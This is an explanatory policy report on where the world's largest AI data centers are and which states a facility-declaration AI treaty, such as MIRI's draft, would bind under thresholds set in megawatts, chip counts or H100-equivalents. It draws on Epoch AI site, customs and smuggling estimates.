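# Where the Largest AI Clusters Are, and Which States a Facility-Based AI Treaty Would Bind

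## What a facility declaration asks of a state

A facility declaration is a formal report in which a state tells its treaty partners, or an agency that serves them, where its large AI computing sites are and what they contain. Several groups of researchers have proposed treaties on advanced AI that would rely on such reports, but no such treaty is in force. One of the most detailed proposals comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers want to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the proposal in fifteen articles with commentary and concedes that the political will to adopt it does not exist.

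A duty to declare is formally the same for every signatory. It would burden some states heavily and others hardly at all, because most of the largest sites are in the United States, with a smaller share in China and only a few elsewhere.

### Chips, clusters and sites

An AI chip, such as Nvidia's H100 or Google's TPU, is a processor for training or running AI models. An AI cluster is a network of these chips that can work on one job, and the buildings that house it make up a data center site. Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates the size of these sites from satellite images and permits, treats buildings as one site if they are near each other (under 10 kilometres, as a rule of thumb) and share a hardware owner or an operator, whether or not a network connects them. One site can therefore hold several clusters, so a treaty has to specify whether it counts clusters or sites.

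A facility's size can be measured by its computing capacity, in H100-equivalents (H100e), or by its IT power, in megawatts. Epoch AI's *Methodology* calculates a site's H100e by multiplying the number of its chips by each chip's peak 8-bit speed, then dividing by the H100's 8-bit speed of about 1.98 × 10^15 operations a second. The MIRI draft uses 16-bit speed instead. An H100 counts as one under both rules, but a chip whose 8-bit speed is not double its 16-bit speed would have a different size under each. IT power is the electrical capacity that serves the computing hardware, excluding cooling.

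A Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, shows how the units relate. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists the site at about 199,000 H100e, 237 megawatts of IT power and a capital cost of $9 billion. The whole facility would draw about 284 megawatts at peak, using the 20 percent overhead that Epoch AI assumes by default for companies like Google. Its IT power makes the site frontier-scale, a label for the largest clusters of their time that now starts at roughly 100 megawatts of IT power. Epoch AI expects the site's computing capacity to grow about 4.5-fold by the third quarter of 2028, but its IT power only 1.7-fold, so a threshold in megawatts that matches one in H100e today will no longer match it within two years.

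### Why treaty designers turn to buildings

The designers of facility-based treaties worry about AI models, and regulating buildings is an indirect way to address that worry. As Scher and colleagues acknowledge, nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do before it is trained, so the designers use computing resources as the closest measurable proxy. Training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips. One H100 draws 700 watts, so a hundred thousand of them need 70 megawatts before cooling.

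Power use on that scale requires visible equipment. Analysts at Epoch AI look for cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and a nearby substation, which together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest sites use as much power as small cities and go from empty land to operation in under two years. Although that is fast for construction, it is much too slow for an operator to move a site ahead of an inspection.

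In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude that satellites can reliably detect facilities of 10 megawatts or more, or about 10,000 H100e, and expect that detection might fail below that size. Larger facilities may also be missed. Epoch AI notes that Amazon's standard buildings show no obvious fans and can still house tens of thousands of chips.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) makes a respectable case for putting chips ahead of buildings. It argues that monitors should track chips from the factory, because very few firms make them and because distributed training could let many modest data centers act as one large one. The MIRI draft, which Scher later co-wrote, tracks new chips from production onward and also has states declare the sites that hold existing ones. Those declarations matter because millions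 of chips have already been sold. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis, most of that capacity would be declared when states join, and detection would be needed for whatever they leave out.

### From finding the sites to admitting inspectors

Article V of the MIRI draft makes each party responsible for the clusters within its jurisdiction. In practice, that means the host state, where the cluster is located. If an American company owns a site abroad, the natural reading is that the host state declares it, not the United States.

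A government must first find out which clusters it hosts. The draft allows 120 days for this after the treaty takes effect. Finding the biggest sites should take days or weeks, and intelligence agencies probably know about them already. Finding smaller clusters is closer to police work and requires methods such as compulsory reporting by owners, sales records from chip and server makers, interviews with technicians, rewards for handing in chips, and stings on smugglers. Even a willing government may not know about all the chips in its territory. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have likely brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China.

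For the register, the state then reports each cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. The list omits the owner, though the state would know who it is because owners must report to their own government first. The register must be updated at least every 90 days. Before moving any AI chips, even within its own borders, a state must give 14 days' notice and wait for approval from the treaty's technical body. Broken chips stay on the register until that body certifies their destruction.

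The draft goes beyond an ordinary declaration by also having states gather their chips into fewer places. Large data centers can stay where they are and remain privately owned. Clusters below about 1,000 H100e would mostly move into bigger facilities, and their owners would keep using them remotely.

Finally, the state has to admit inspectors. Their basic task seems fairly routine, judging by *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), which covers American export controls rather than a treaty. The company uploads its documents, and an auditor checks the serial numbers of a random sample of chips against the inventory, takes photographs stamped with time and place, and writes up any discrepancies. Some of the paperwork exists already, because the US Bureau of Industry and Security requires operators in its Data Center Validated End User programme to keep inventory logs and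 report twice a year. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now, but labour-intensive and unable to show what happens between visits. The MIRI draft addresses the second drawback with continuous checks on how declared clusters use their chips, at first through inspectors with ongoing physical access. It lists tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power and network traffic among the possible tools. A suspected site elsewhere in the country must open to inspectors within 24 hours of a demand, at most 20 times a year.

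### The line at 16 H100-equivalents

The draft sets a very low threshold for declaration. A state must declare any set of chips with a combined capacity above 16 H100e if the chips sit in one place, work together over a network, or share links faster than 25 gigabits a second. Three ordinary eight-chip H100 servers in one building exceed this threshold, and the Omaha site has more than 12,000 times the threshold capacity.

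The number follows from the limits on training elsewhere in the draft. Article IV bans training runs above 10^24 operations and puts runs above 10^22 under supervision. Sixteen H100s at half their peak 8-bit speed perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so they reach the supervised level in 7.3 days and the banned level in two years. Someone with an undeclared cluster just under the line could thus do a little training that ought to have supervision, but would find the forbidden kind impractical. Scher and colleagues do the same sum for larger clusters, and set a timetable for registering them:

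| Cluster size (H100e) | Time to reach 10^22 operations | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | under 2 minutes | about 3 hours | day 1 |
| 10,000 | about 17 minutes | 1.2 days | day 1 |
| 1,000 | about 3 hours | 12 days | day 10 |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | day 100 |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | year 2 |

They have other reasons for drawing the line at sixteen H100s. That many chips cost around $500,000 in 2025, so hobbyists would not cross the line by accident. A lower line would also be even harder to enforce. They consider sites with 100,000 chips easy to find and those with 10,000 likely easy, are unsure about 1,000, and expect real difficulty below 100.

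That last admission is awkward because the threshold is well within the range where Scher and colleagues expect trouble. The timetable reflects the difficulty, since Article V requires a full register within 120 days, while the appendix allows two years for clusters of between 16 and 100 H100e. They consider starting with the largest sites and working down, but this would give states more time to hide chips.

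A threshold of 16 H100e would not stay adequate by itself. The draft uses an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability threefold each year. At that rate, the threshold would have to fall to about 5 H100e after one year and below 2 after two, which is a large part of why the draft also bans research into such algorithms. A footnote in *Article II*, If Anyone Builds It's web version of the text, describes 16 as twice the limit that the accompanying book presents as clearly safe, and the commentary acknowledges that the figure may have to drop to 8.

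The threshold of 16 is meant for a treaty that would stop a certain kind of training everywhere, but a treaty whose parties only wanted to know where the frontier-scale clusters are could set its threshold thousands of times higher.

### What a state gives up

The burden on a state has four parts, which can vary independently. One is the number of sites it must declare. This part is mostly clerical and depends heavily on the threshold. Relatively few facilities hold the vast majority of AI chips, so lowering the threshold adds many sites to the register but little capacity.

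A declaration also opens a share of the country's computing capacity to inspection. A state whose universities, ministries and only AI company all depend on a single large cluster would file one entry, and foreign inspectors would then have access to all of its capacity. A neighbour with forty sites, ten of them over the threshold, would file ten entries but might keep much of its capacity uninspected.

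The risk to secrets depends largely on what inspectors check. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues separate two jobs: confirming that declared uses of chips are what the operator claims, and confirming that nobody is using chips without declaring it, whether at known or hidden sites. A register of sites and their chip counts helps with finding undeclared use, and it reveals fairly little about a large site that satellites can already see. It might still expose some business arrangements, since Epoch AI finds that which AI company rents which data center is often secret. Checking declared uses involves the models, training data and code, which a rival would most like to steal. Baker and colleagues propose devices that would check these without revealing them, but many of the devices do not exist yet or have not been seriously tested.

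The MIRI draft allows lighter physical access at sensitive facilities such as military ones. It also requires the technical body to pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China, the two states at the core of the agreement. Both governments would therefore receive any register that another state files.

The last part is growth, meaning the computing capacity and more capable AI that a state could have had without the treaty. Unlike a cap, a duty to declare does not directly limit this growth.

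### Declaring and capping

The two kinds of treaty are easy to confuse because the best-known drafts contain both. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven include a registry of chip locations and seven provide for on-site inspectors. Only two would cap chip production, and only the MIRI draft would have states consolidate their chips in monitored facilities. These designers support tracking hardware much more widely than limiting its quantity.

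The MIRI draft includes a declare-only stage in an appendix on how states might work up to the full agreement. The United States and China first exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems, including the locations and capacities of the data centers, and notify each other of major training runs. Other states begin to disclose, voluntarily, how many data centers they have above an agreed size. No state has to stop anything at this stage, so the burden is some clerical work and some lost secrecy, and it is close to zero for a state with no large site.

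The full treaty would require much more of states than declaring their facilities. It bans training above 10^24 operations, a limit that developers had already exceeded by 2025; Scher and colleagues cite DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model trained with about three times that amount. The treaty's governing council could also limit the world's yearly output of AI chips to replacements and modest expansion. A state with large clusters could no longer train frontier models on the hardware it bought for that purpose, though it could still run existing ones. A state without clusters would still have nothing to declare, but it would give up much of its chance to build an AI industry later.

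A state that withdraws would have to give twelve months' notice. Within that time, it would have to either send its covered clusters to a place abroad that the council approves or permanently disable them, so leaving would not return it to the position it held before joining.

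## Where the largest AI clusters stand

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) was the first broad public attempt to count the world's AI clusters by country. It found about 75 percent of the measured computing performance in the United States and 15 percent in China. Britain, Germany and Japan, which had long run some of the biggest scientific supercomputers, had marginal shares. These figures are for early 2025 and cover only the clusters the researchers could find, which they estimated held 10 to 20 percent of world capacity.

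Pilz and colleagues found the clusters through automated web searches, existing lists of supercomputers, company announcements and a dataset of notable AI models. A system qualified if it stood on a single campus and had at least 1 percent of the performance of the world's leading system when it started up. They found about half of the systems used for the 25 largest known training runs, a higher share than overall. They believe that the country shares are broadly representative despite the gaps. This is their judgement rather than a finding, because nobody knew where the other 80 to 90 percent was, and publicised clusters are not a random sample.

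The Chinese entries are the weakest. Epoch AI, which hosts the dataset, publishes them without names or links and rounds their specifications to one significant figure to protect its sources. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the Chinese numbers as lower bounds and leave China out of their chart of planned capacity. Epoch AI has since retired the dataset, which is now out of date. The leading cluster in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, needed about 300 megawatts, less than a third of what the largest site can draw now. World capacity has been growing 3.3-fold a year, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). At that rate, most of today's capacity was added after the count ended.

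A newer estimate of each country's share tracks chips instead of clusters. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives the headline result of an October 2026 analysis that combines customs records with data on domestic production. Since 2022, 72 percent of AI computing capacity has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips that China makes itself. That leaves about 18 percent for all other countries. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario project about Europe's position in AI, puts Europe's share at roughly 5 percent.

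Customs records can include chips bound for unannounced data centers, but they have gaps. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of corresponding exports. Epoch AI considers the mismatch consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggling. National totals also don't show whether a country's chips are in a few large sites or many small ones.

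### The largest sites

The main public source on individual sites is Epoch AI's newer database of AI data centers. As of November 2026, Epoch AI estimates that the database covers 45 percent of the world's working AI capacity, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 30 to 78 percent. Epoch AI makes this estimate by comparing the capacity of the sites in the database with that of all AI chips sold.

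The three largest working sites are all in the United States, as are the five largest that companies are building or expanding. The table combines the two rankings in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

| Site | Location | Working IT power (MW) | Planned IT power (MW) | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | Indiana | 1,037 | 1,925 | 2028 |
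| Colossus 2 | Tennessee | 946 | 1,531 | 2027 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | Texas | 824 | outside the top five | – |
| Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin | Wisconsin | outside the top three | 2,263 | 2028 |
| OpenAI Stargate New Mexico | New Mexico | outside the top three | 1,750 | 2028 |
| Meta Hyperion | Louisiana | outside the top three | 1,632 | 2028 |

For scale, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI ranks New Carlisle first by power but treats SpaceX's Colossus 2 as the world's largest by computing capacity.

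Epoch AI's site-by-site figures from around June 2026 list more than fifty sites, only five of them outside the United States. The largest of the five was DayOne's Nusajaya site in Malaysia, with about 280,000 H100e, followed by Alibaba's Zhangbei site in northern China with 130,000, Oracle's site at Batam, Indonesia, with 84,000, and a campus at Sines, Portugal, with 32,000. The fifth, Stargate UAE in Abu Dhabi, had nothing running yet. Epoch AI projected 250,000 H100e there by December 2026 and 2 million by the start of 2028, which would make it one of the largest sites in the world if construction stays on schedule.

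That condition applies to every planned figure. Epoch AI includes a planned site only once construction has started and completion looks likely, but by mid-2026 its analysts had still seen no capacity running at Stargate New Mexico or Hyperion. Microsoft paused the second phase of Fairwater Wisconsin in January 2025. Announcements without construction are even weaker evidence. Europe 2031 counts almost 24 gigawatts of gigawatt-scale announcements in the Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil. The world had about 30 gigawatts of AI data center capacity at the start of 2026, so a ranking that mixes announcements with working sites depends heavily on which announcements it includes.

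### How analysts infer a site's power

Companies seldom publish the power of a site, so Epoch AI's analysts mostly infer it from the outdoor cooling equipment that removes the chips' heat. They identify the type of cooling unit, count the units and their fans, and measure the fans. A statistical model they fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products converts those measurements into cooling capacity. The analysts then subtract an allowance for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies, to get IT power.

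One building at Google's Omaha site has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model estimates their cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts. A permit document states the towers' water flow, which can be used to check this estimate. The standard conversion from flow to heat gives almost exactly the same number.

American data centers normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel backup generators, and the permit documents list the number of generators and the power of each. If the generators can carry the whole site, their combined power is a fair guide to the site's peak demand. This estimate is becoming less reliable because the largest AI sites increasingly have backup power well below their peak demand. Permits also show planned buildings, which satellite images cannot.

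Chip counts are the most reliable evidence but the hardest to get. When analysts know the number and type of chips, they multiply the number by the server power per chip and add 14 percent for other computing equipment. At Abilene, they compared six estimates from different sources, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts of total power per building, and settled on 147.

Epoch AI expects about 80 percent of its estimates of IT power to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For Colossus 2, that means a range of about 680 to 1,320 megawatts, so the order of the top three could easily be wrong. Misidentifying equipment can produce larger errors. Analysts once mistook air-cooled condensers at Fairwater Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

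Figures in H100e have another source of error, because analysts usually do not know which chips a building contains. They assume it has the chips its owner was acquiring about three months before it opened.

### What the database misses

The database has several biases, not all in the same direction. Epoch AI generally includes sites that will reach about 100 megawatts of IT power, but accepts smaller ones outside the United States for a more balanced global picture. A simple count of sites therefore includes more foreign ones than it would under a uniform threshold. The database also omits small data centers, which could together hold many chips, and most sites that opened before 2024.

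Access to permits varies within the United States and much more between countries. Without permits, analysts have less chance of learning that a site exists, and little chance of seeing its later phases before construction begins. China is the extreme case. Globaia's *The Build-out*, an interactive chart made from a September 2026 copy of the database, shows 86 sites, three of them in China. According to its notes, the Chinese count is low because of what open sources can verify, and the chart should not be read as a map of where companies build.

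Sites outside the United States account for only about 7 percent of working H100e in the site database's mid-2026 figures, while the customs analysis puts about 28 percent of the world's capacity outside the United States. The two cover different periods, but the gap is wide enough to conclude that the database misses a larger share of foreign capacity than of American capacity, despite its lower bar for including foreign sites.

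An independent count of the largest AI clusters would help, but there does not seem to be a public one. The nearest candidate, the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, examines two sites, and its author had worked on Epoch AI's database. It is more useful as a test of satellite imagery as a method. It finds that the images are good for following construction but poorly suited to discovering data centers, so a count still depends on someone mentioning each site first. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, has its own data center model that uses satellite images, but sells it privately.

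One of the two cases also shows that company announcements can be unreliable. In October 2024, Khazna, an Emirati builder, announced a 100-megawatt data center in Ajman and promised to have it working by the third quarter of 2025. In April 2025 it reported that the steel structures were complete. But an image from earlier that month shows that the builders had not finished the foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion around August. By then Khazna had moved the end of the first phase to December 2026.

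These methods can also be used on Chinese sites. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) tracks Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia building by building. Satellite images showed when the cooling towers were running, through coloured streaks from moving fans, condensed water vapour in one image, and cars parked in front of a building in another. A local-government notice from September 2026 showed that one more building had passed a completion check. To estimate the number of chips in a building still under construction, analysts multiplied its reported capacity by the share of racks reportedly in use across the area, about 76 percent.

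Horinger has an estimated 170 megawatts of IT power and 81,000 H100e of computing capacity, and is projected to reach 351 megawatts and 141,000 H100e in early 2028. It has 18 percent of Colossus 2's power but only about 7 percent of its computing capacity, because Huawei's chips do less computation per watt. Even if Horinger's actual power were 1.4 times the estimate, it would have 238 megawatts, far less than any of the three leading American clusters.

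### Why some rankings put the Emirates second

TRG Datacenters' *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025* ranks countries by AI capacity in a very different order. It puts the United States first with 39.7 million H100e and the United Arab Emirates second with 23.1 million, followed by Saudi Arabia, South Korea, France and India. China is seventh with 400,000. Voronoi (2025) repeats the American and Emirati figures and describes the American one as nearly half of global compute.

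The Emirati figure cannot be the capacity of working chips, because it exceeds the world's total capacity, which Stanford HAI puts at 17.1 million H100e and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts at around 20 million. TRG's own page also lists about 188,000 AI chips for the Emirates, so each chip would have to match about 120 H100s to reach that figure.

TRG took its data from the dataset that Epoch AI later retired, in which two planned projects account for 22.5 million of the 23.1 million H100e total. Epoch AI entered 20 million H100e for a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi planned for 2030, noting that this was "a very rough estimate" based on the stated power and completion year. It entered another 2.5 million for the second phase of Stargate UAE, which is part of the same campus, so the two entries overlap.

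The other surprises in the ranking also come from counting planned projects. South Korea's 5.1 million H100e matches a single planned 3-gigawatt site, and three planned projects supply nearly all of Saudi Arabia's 7.2 million. The American total also seems to include a rumoured Meta campus that Epoch AI had listed at 20 million H100e and marked as unlikely.

China falls to seventh because the dataset contains few planned Chinese clusters to inflate its total. TRG counts 230 clusters there, more than in any other country, but only 289 megawatts across all of them. Horinger alone now has more than half that much power.

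### How much capacity China has

Chip supply gives a better handle on China than any list of sites, because China cannot run more AI chips than it has bought, made or smuggled. The published shares still differ by a factor of three:

| Estimate | China's share | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Pilz and colleagues, early 2025 | 15% | 16-bit performance of the clusters they found |
| Epoch AI, end of 2025 | just over 5% | H100e that Chinese companies own, without smuggled chips |
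| Europe 2031, from Epoch AI's ownership data | 11.5% | the power those companies' chips need |
| Epoch AI, since 2022 | about 10% | H100e by country, from customs and production data |

Much of the disagreement comes from what each estimate measures. The figure of just over 5 percent, from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, covers Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that went to mainland Chinese customers. Epoch AI assigns all of Huawei's AI chips to China because it has no evidence of significant sales elsewhere. Europe 2031 starts from the same database but counts gigawatts, which more than doubles China's share for the reason seen at Horinger. Its forecast notes that gigawatts overstate China's computing capacity.

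Smuggled chips are a bigger problem because their paperwork is missing or false. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. On the export side, it adds up the missing chips reported in indictments and press investigations, nearly 300,000 H100e, and scales the total up for undetected cases, which gives a median of about 530,000. On the Chinese side, it multiplies the number of grey-market sellers by the volume each might handle, which gives about 700,000.

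Both routes involve a lot of guessing. Two alleged schemes, one involving employees of the server maker Supermicro and the other the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, make up about 90 percent of the reported diversions, and courts have not yet tested most of the allegations. The range is wide in large part because the report assumes that investigators detect between 10 and 80 percent of smuggling.

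Two earlier estimates support Epoch AI's less than they seem to, because the three are not independent. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, put the number at 140,000 chips for 2024 alone. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk started from that figure and arrived at a cumulative 452,000 H100e. Epoch AI also used part of the think tank's model for its own estimate.

Just over 5 percent of a world total of 20 million H100e is a little over 1 million, similar to the figure of about 1.1 million that *Diversion and resale* implies for what China had bought legally or made at home. Adding the median estimate for smuggling gives a rough total of 1.8 million, or 9 percent of the world's capacity, close to the 10 percent in the customs analysis. The low end of the smuggling range gives about 7 percent, and the high end gives between 13 and 14 percent.

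The true figure could lie outside that range. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* tracks five chip designers, of which only Huawei is Chinese, so any chips from smaller Chinese firms would add to the total. But delivered chips may not be installed for some time, so the number in use could be lower. A count of clusters by location should exclude computing capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad.

Even if the highest estimate of smuggling were correct, the United States would still have about five times China's capacity. China is also unlikely to have an undiscovered cluster as large as Colossus 2. Such a site would need nearly 1.2 million H100e, about two-thirds of all the AI chips that China probably had at the end of 2025. If its chips were only as energy-efficient as those at Horinger, it would draw more than 2 gigawatts.

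How China has distributed its chips remains uncertain. Horinger and Zhangbei together hold around 210,000 H100e, a little over a tenth of China's estimated 1.8 million. The rest could fill about twenty sites the size of Horinger, which would give China many frontier-scale clusters, or it could be spread over several hundred small ones. The retired dataset suggests the chips are spread out, since the 230 Chinese clusters in TRG's count averaged only about 1,700 H100e. But those entries date from 2025 or earlier, and Horinger's first building opened only in June 2025. American intelligence agencies may know more, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which also attempts a national total, expresses the hope that the US government secretly maintains a credible estimate.

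## Which states a declaration would bind

Based on public evidence, a duty to declare every site of 100 megawatts or more would bind three host states: the United States, China and Malaysia. Raising the threshold to 1 gigawatt would leave only the United States. Lowering it to 10,000 H100e would add at least five more states, each with one known site.

### How many states each threshold reaches

The counts below come mostly from Globaia's copy of Epoch AI's site data, as of the start of September 2026. They cover the 61 sites in the copy with a planned capacity of up to about 551,000 H100e, plus eight larger ones. Seven of the larger sites are American: Colossus 2, New Carlisle, Abilene, Meta's Prometheus, Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta, and Google's sites at Pryor and Omaha. The eighth is Nusajaya in Malaysia. Only operating capacity counts toward a threshold.

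| Declaration threshold | Host states, at least | Known working sites, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigawatt of IT power | 1 | United States 2 |
| 100 megawatts of IT power | 3 | United States 37, China 3, Malaysia 1 |
| 10,000 H100e | 8 | United States 55, China 3, and 1 each in Australia, Britain, Indonesia, Malaysia, Norway and Portugal |

All of these figures are minimums because the database is incomplete, especially outside the United States. The undercount is probably worst for China. Its three listed sites are Zhangbei, Horinger and a campus at Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia that belongs to the Chinese data center company VNET. Together they hold about 272,000 H100e in Globaia's copy of the database, or about 15 percent of the 1.8 million that China probably had at the end of 2025. Lowering the threshold from 100 megawatts to 10,000 H100e adds 18 American sites but no Chinese ones, though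 China probably has some sites between those sizes. Epoch AI mainly looks for sites of about 100 megawatts, so the bottom row of the table is the least complete.

The top row's list of states is reliable even though its count of sites is uncertain. Epoch AI's latest ranking lists Colossus 2 at 1,246 megawatts, up from 946, so it and New Carlisle, at 1,037, are now both above 1 gigawatt. These estimates can easily be wrong by a factor of 1.4, so either site might be below that threshold. But no known site outside the United States comes close to it. Epoch AI puts Nusajaya at 473 megawatts, and even 1.4 times that would be only 662.

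At a threshold of 100 megawatts, the same margin of error matters for Britain. Google's site at Waltham Cross, north of London, is estimated at 88 megawatts, but its true power could plausibly be anywhere from 63 to 123. The British government could find out by asking Google, but outsiders would find it harder to check whether Britain had declared everything it should.

Some entries also depend on guesses about when a site opened. Australia is in the table because of a site in Melbourne, where the Australian company Firmus has announced 18,400 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The building did not look quite finished in a satellite image from May 2026, and the analysts allowed another three months before counting it as working.

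The MIRI draft's threshold of 16 H100e would reach nearly every state where a university or company runs its own AI cluster. Seven of Nvidia's B300 chips exceed it at 8-bit speed, so a single server with the usual eight would be enough. There is no good count of clusters that small, but *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) gives a rough idea of how widely computing projects have spread. It searched 193 countries and found 775 data center projects in 123 countries outside the United States. Many of these were only plans or had no reported link to AI, and the search was not designed to find a university's server room. The number of states with something to declare could therefore be higher or lower than 123, but it would be far more than eight states.

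### Chips, megawatts or H100e

Alibaba's Zhangbei site has almost the same computing capacity as a site in Dalton, Georgia, whose chips belong to the American cloud company CoreWeave. Comparing the two shows how much the choice of unit matters. The figures are from Globaia's copy.

| | Zhangbei | Dalton |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | Nvidia H20 | Nvidia B300 |
| Number of chips | 213,211 | 12,750 |
| IT power (MW) | 169 | 28 |
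| Computing capacity (H100e) | 31,885 | 32,239 |

Nvidia slowed down the H20 chip to comply with American limits on exports to China. It takes about 17 H20s to match the peak 8-bit speed of one B300. A threshold of 100,000 chips or 100 megawatts would therefore cover Zhangbei but not Dalton. A threshold of 10,000 H100e would cover both, and one of 50,000 H100e would cover neither.

The analysts seem to have calculated the Zhangbei chip count by dividing the site's estimated power by the needs of an assumed chip, and the Dalton count looks like the result of a similar division. Their notes on Zhangbei describe its cooling equipment and nothing inside the buildings. In December 2025, snow in the fan openings of some new chillers suggested that those were off while their neighbours were running. At two Microsoft sites in San Antonio, Texas, the analysts also list exactly 12,750 B300s for an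 expansion of 28 megawatts. Power is therefore the firmest figure for both Zhangbei and Dalton, and the other figures depend on which chips the analysts believe are there.

Estimates of a site's computing capacity can change a great deal when analysts revise their view of which chips it holds. Epoch AI's mid-2026 figures gave Zhangbei about 130,000 H100e, four times the figure in the September copy. Meta's site in Hillsboro, Oregon, which uses H100s, holds 688 of them per megawatt. At that rate, 169 megawatts would hold about 116,000, so the analysts probably changed their assumption about the chips rather than the buildings. Inspectors could check which chips are installed by reading the labels on a few servers.

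Similar ratios for other sites show how much computing capacity fits under a line at 100 megawatts:

| Chip | Site used for the ratio | H100e in 100 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | Zhangbei, China | 19,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | Horinger, China | 48,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | Hillsboro, United States | 69,000 |
| Nvidia B300 | Dalton, United States | 115,000 |
| Google TPU v6e | Waltham Cross, Britain | 141,000 |
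| Nvidia Rubin | Narvik, Norway (planned) | 288,000 |

A threshold in megawatts therefore places a greater burden per unit of computing capacity on states with older or less efficient chips. At present that means China, because export controls keep the best American chips out of its legal market. Setting the threshold in H100e shifts the burden toward states with the newest chips, which are the United States and the countries where American companies build clusters.

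If negotiators replaced a threshold of 100 megawatts with one of 100,000 H100e, the American count would rise only from 37 sites to 38. Malaysia would still have to declare Nusajaya, and Britain would join the list because Waltham Cross has an estimated 124,000 H100e. In China, Zhangbei would drop out. Horinger might too, because its capacity is 117,000 H100e in Globaia's copy but 81,000 on Epoch AI's own later page. That would leave China with two sites to declare, or one if Horinger is excluded. The choice of unit therefore matters little for the United States, but it can decide whether a state with one or a few sites has to declare any.

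A threshold based on chip count would burden older hardware more than the other measures would. All three known Chinese sites have more than 150,000 chips, so a threshold of 100,000 would cover them. It would not cover Meta's site in Jeffersonville, Indiana, which has about 80,000 B300s and more than six times Zhangbei's computing capacity. Some of Google's older sites would be well over the threshold because they have very large numbers of less powerful chips. The one at Papillion, Nebraska, has about 447,000 chips, which total only about 101,000 H100e.

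More efficient chips would also affect each kind of threshold differently. If the threshold were fixed at 100 megawatts, an operator could quadruple the computing capacity of a site below the threshold by moving from H100s to Rubin chips, without ever having to declare it. A fixed threshold of 10,000 H100e would instead cover smaller sites over time. The smallest declarable site would shrink from about 15 megawatts of H100s to 3.5 megawatts of Rubins, well below the 10 megawatts at which Koopmanschap and Barten expect satellites to start missing facilities. More states would have to declare sites, and their partners would find it harder to check whether they had.

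H100e is the fairest of the three units for comparing peak speed, but Epoch AI cautions that a chip's real usefulness depends on the workload. The H20, for example, has faster memory than the H100, and memory speed often limits how fast a finished model runs. Zhangbei may be much more useful for running models than for training them, and its figure of 31,885 H100e mostly reflects how slow its chips would be at training.

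### Sites in the Gulf, Europe and Southeast Asia

Seven sites in these regions matter most for the count. The table lists working capacity separately from planned capacity, which is the total a site would have once the listed work is finished.

| Site | Hardware owner | Main user | Working | Planned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nusajaya, Malaysia | not named | not named | 473 MW; 280,000 H100e in mid-2026 | no figure |
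| Batam, Indonesia | Oracle (likely) | not named | 72 MW; 84,000 H100e | no growth listed |
| Waltham Cross, Britain | Google | Google DeepMind (speculative) | 88 MW; 124,000 H100e | no growth listed |
| Øvrebø, Norway | CoreWeave | OpenAI (speculative) | 42 MW; 51,000 H100e | no growth listed |
| Narvik, Norway | Nscale (likely) | Microsoft (likely) | none | 92 MW; 265,000 H100e by the end of 2026 |
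| Sines, Portugal | Nscale | Microsoft | 33 MW; 32,000 H100e | 233 MW; 541,000 H100e by September 2027 |
| Stargate UAE, Abu Dhabi | G42, as builder | OpenAI | none in mid-2026 | 250,000 H100e by December 2026; 2 million by early 2028 |

The Gulf has the widest gap between plans and working sites. Stargate UAE is the only Gulf site in the table. Under the plan the partners announced in May 2025, the Emirati company G42 would build it, and OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. If construction stays on schedule, the Emirates will pass the 10,000 H100e threshold by a wide margin as soon as the first phase opens. None of the working sites counted here is in Saudi Arabia, but Richardson and colleagues found projects there with both American and Chinese operators, with American companies making the larger share of the investment.

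Europe's known sites are small. The three operating sites, in Britain, Norway and Portugal, total about 206,000 H100e. Colossus 2 alone has seven times that in Epoch AI's latest ranking. Europe 2031 estimates that Europe has 5 percent of world capacity, which would be around a million H100e, so there must be much more in Europe than these three sites.

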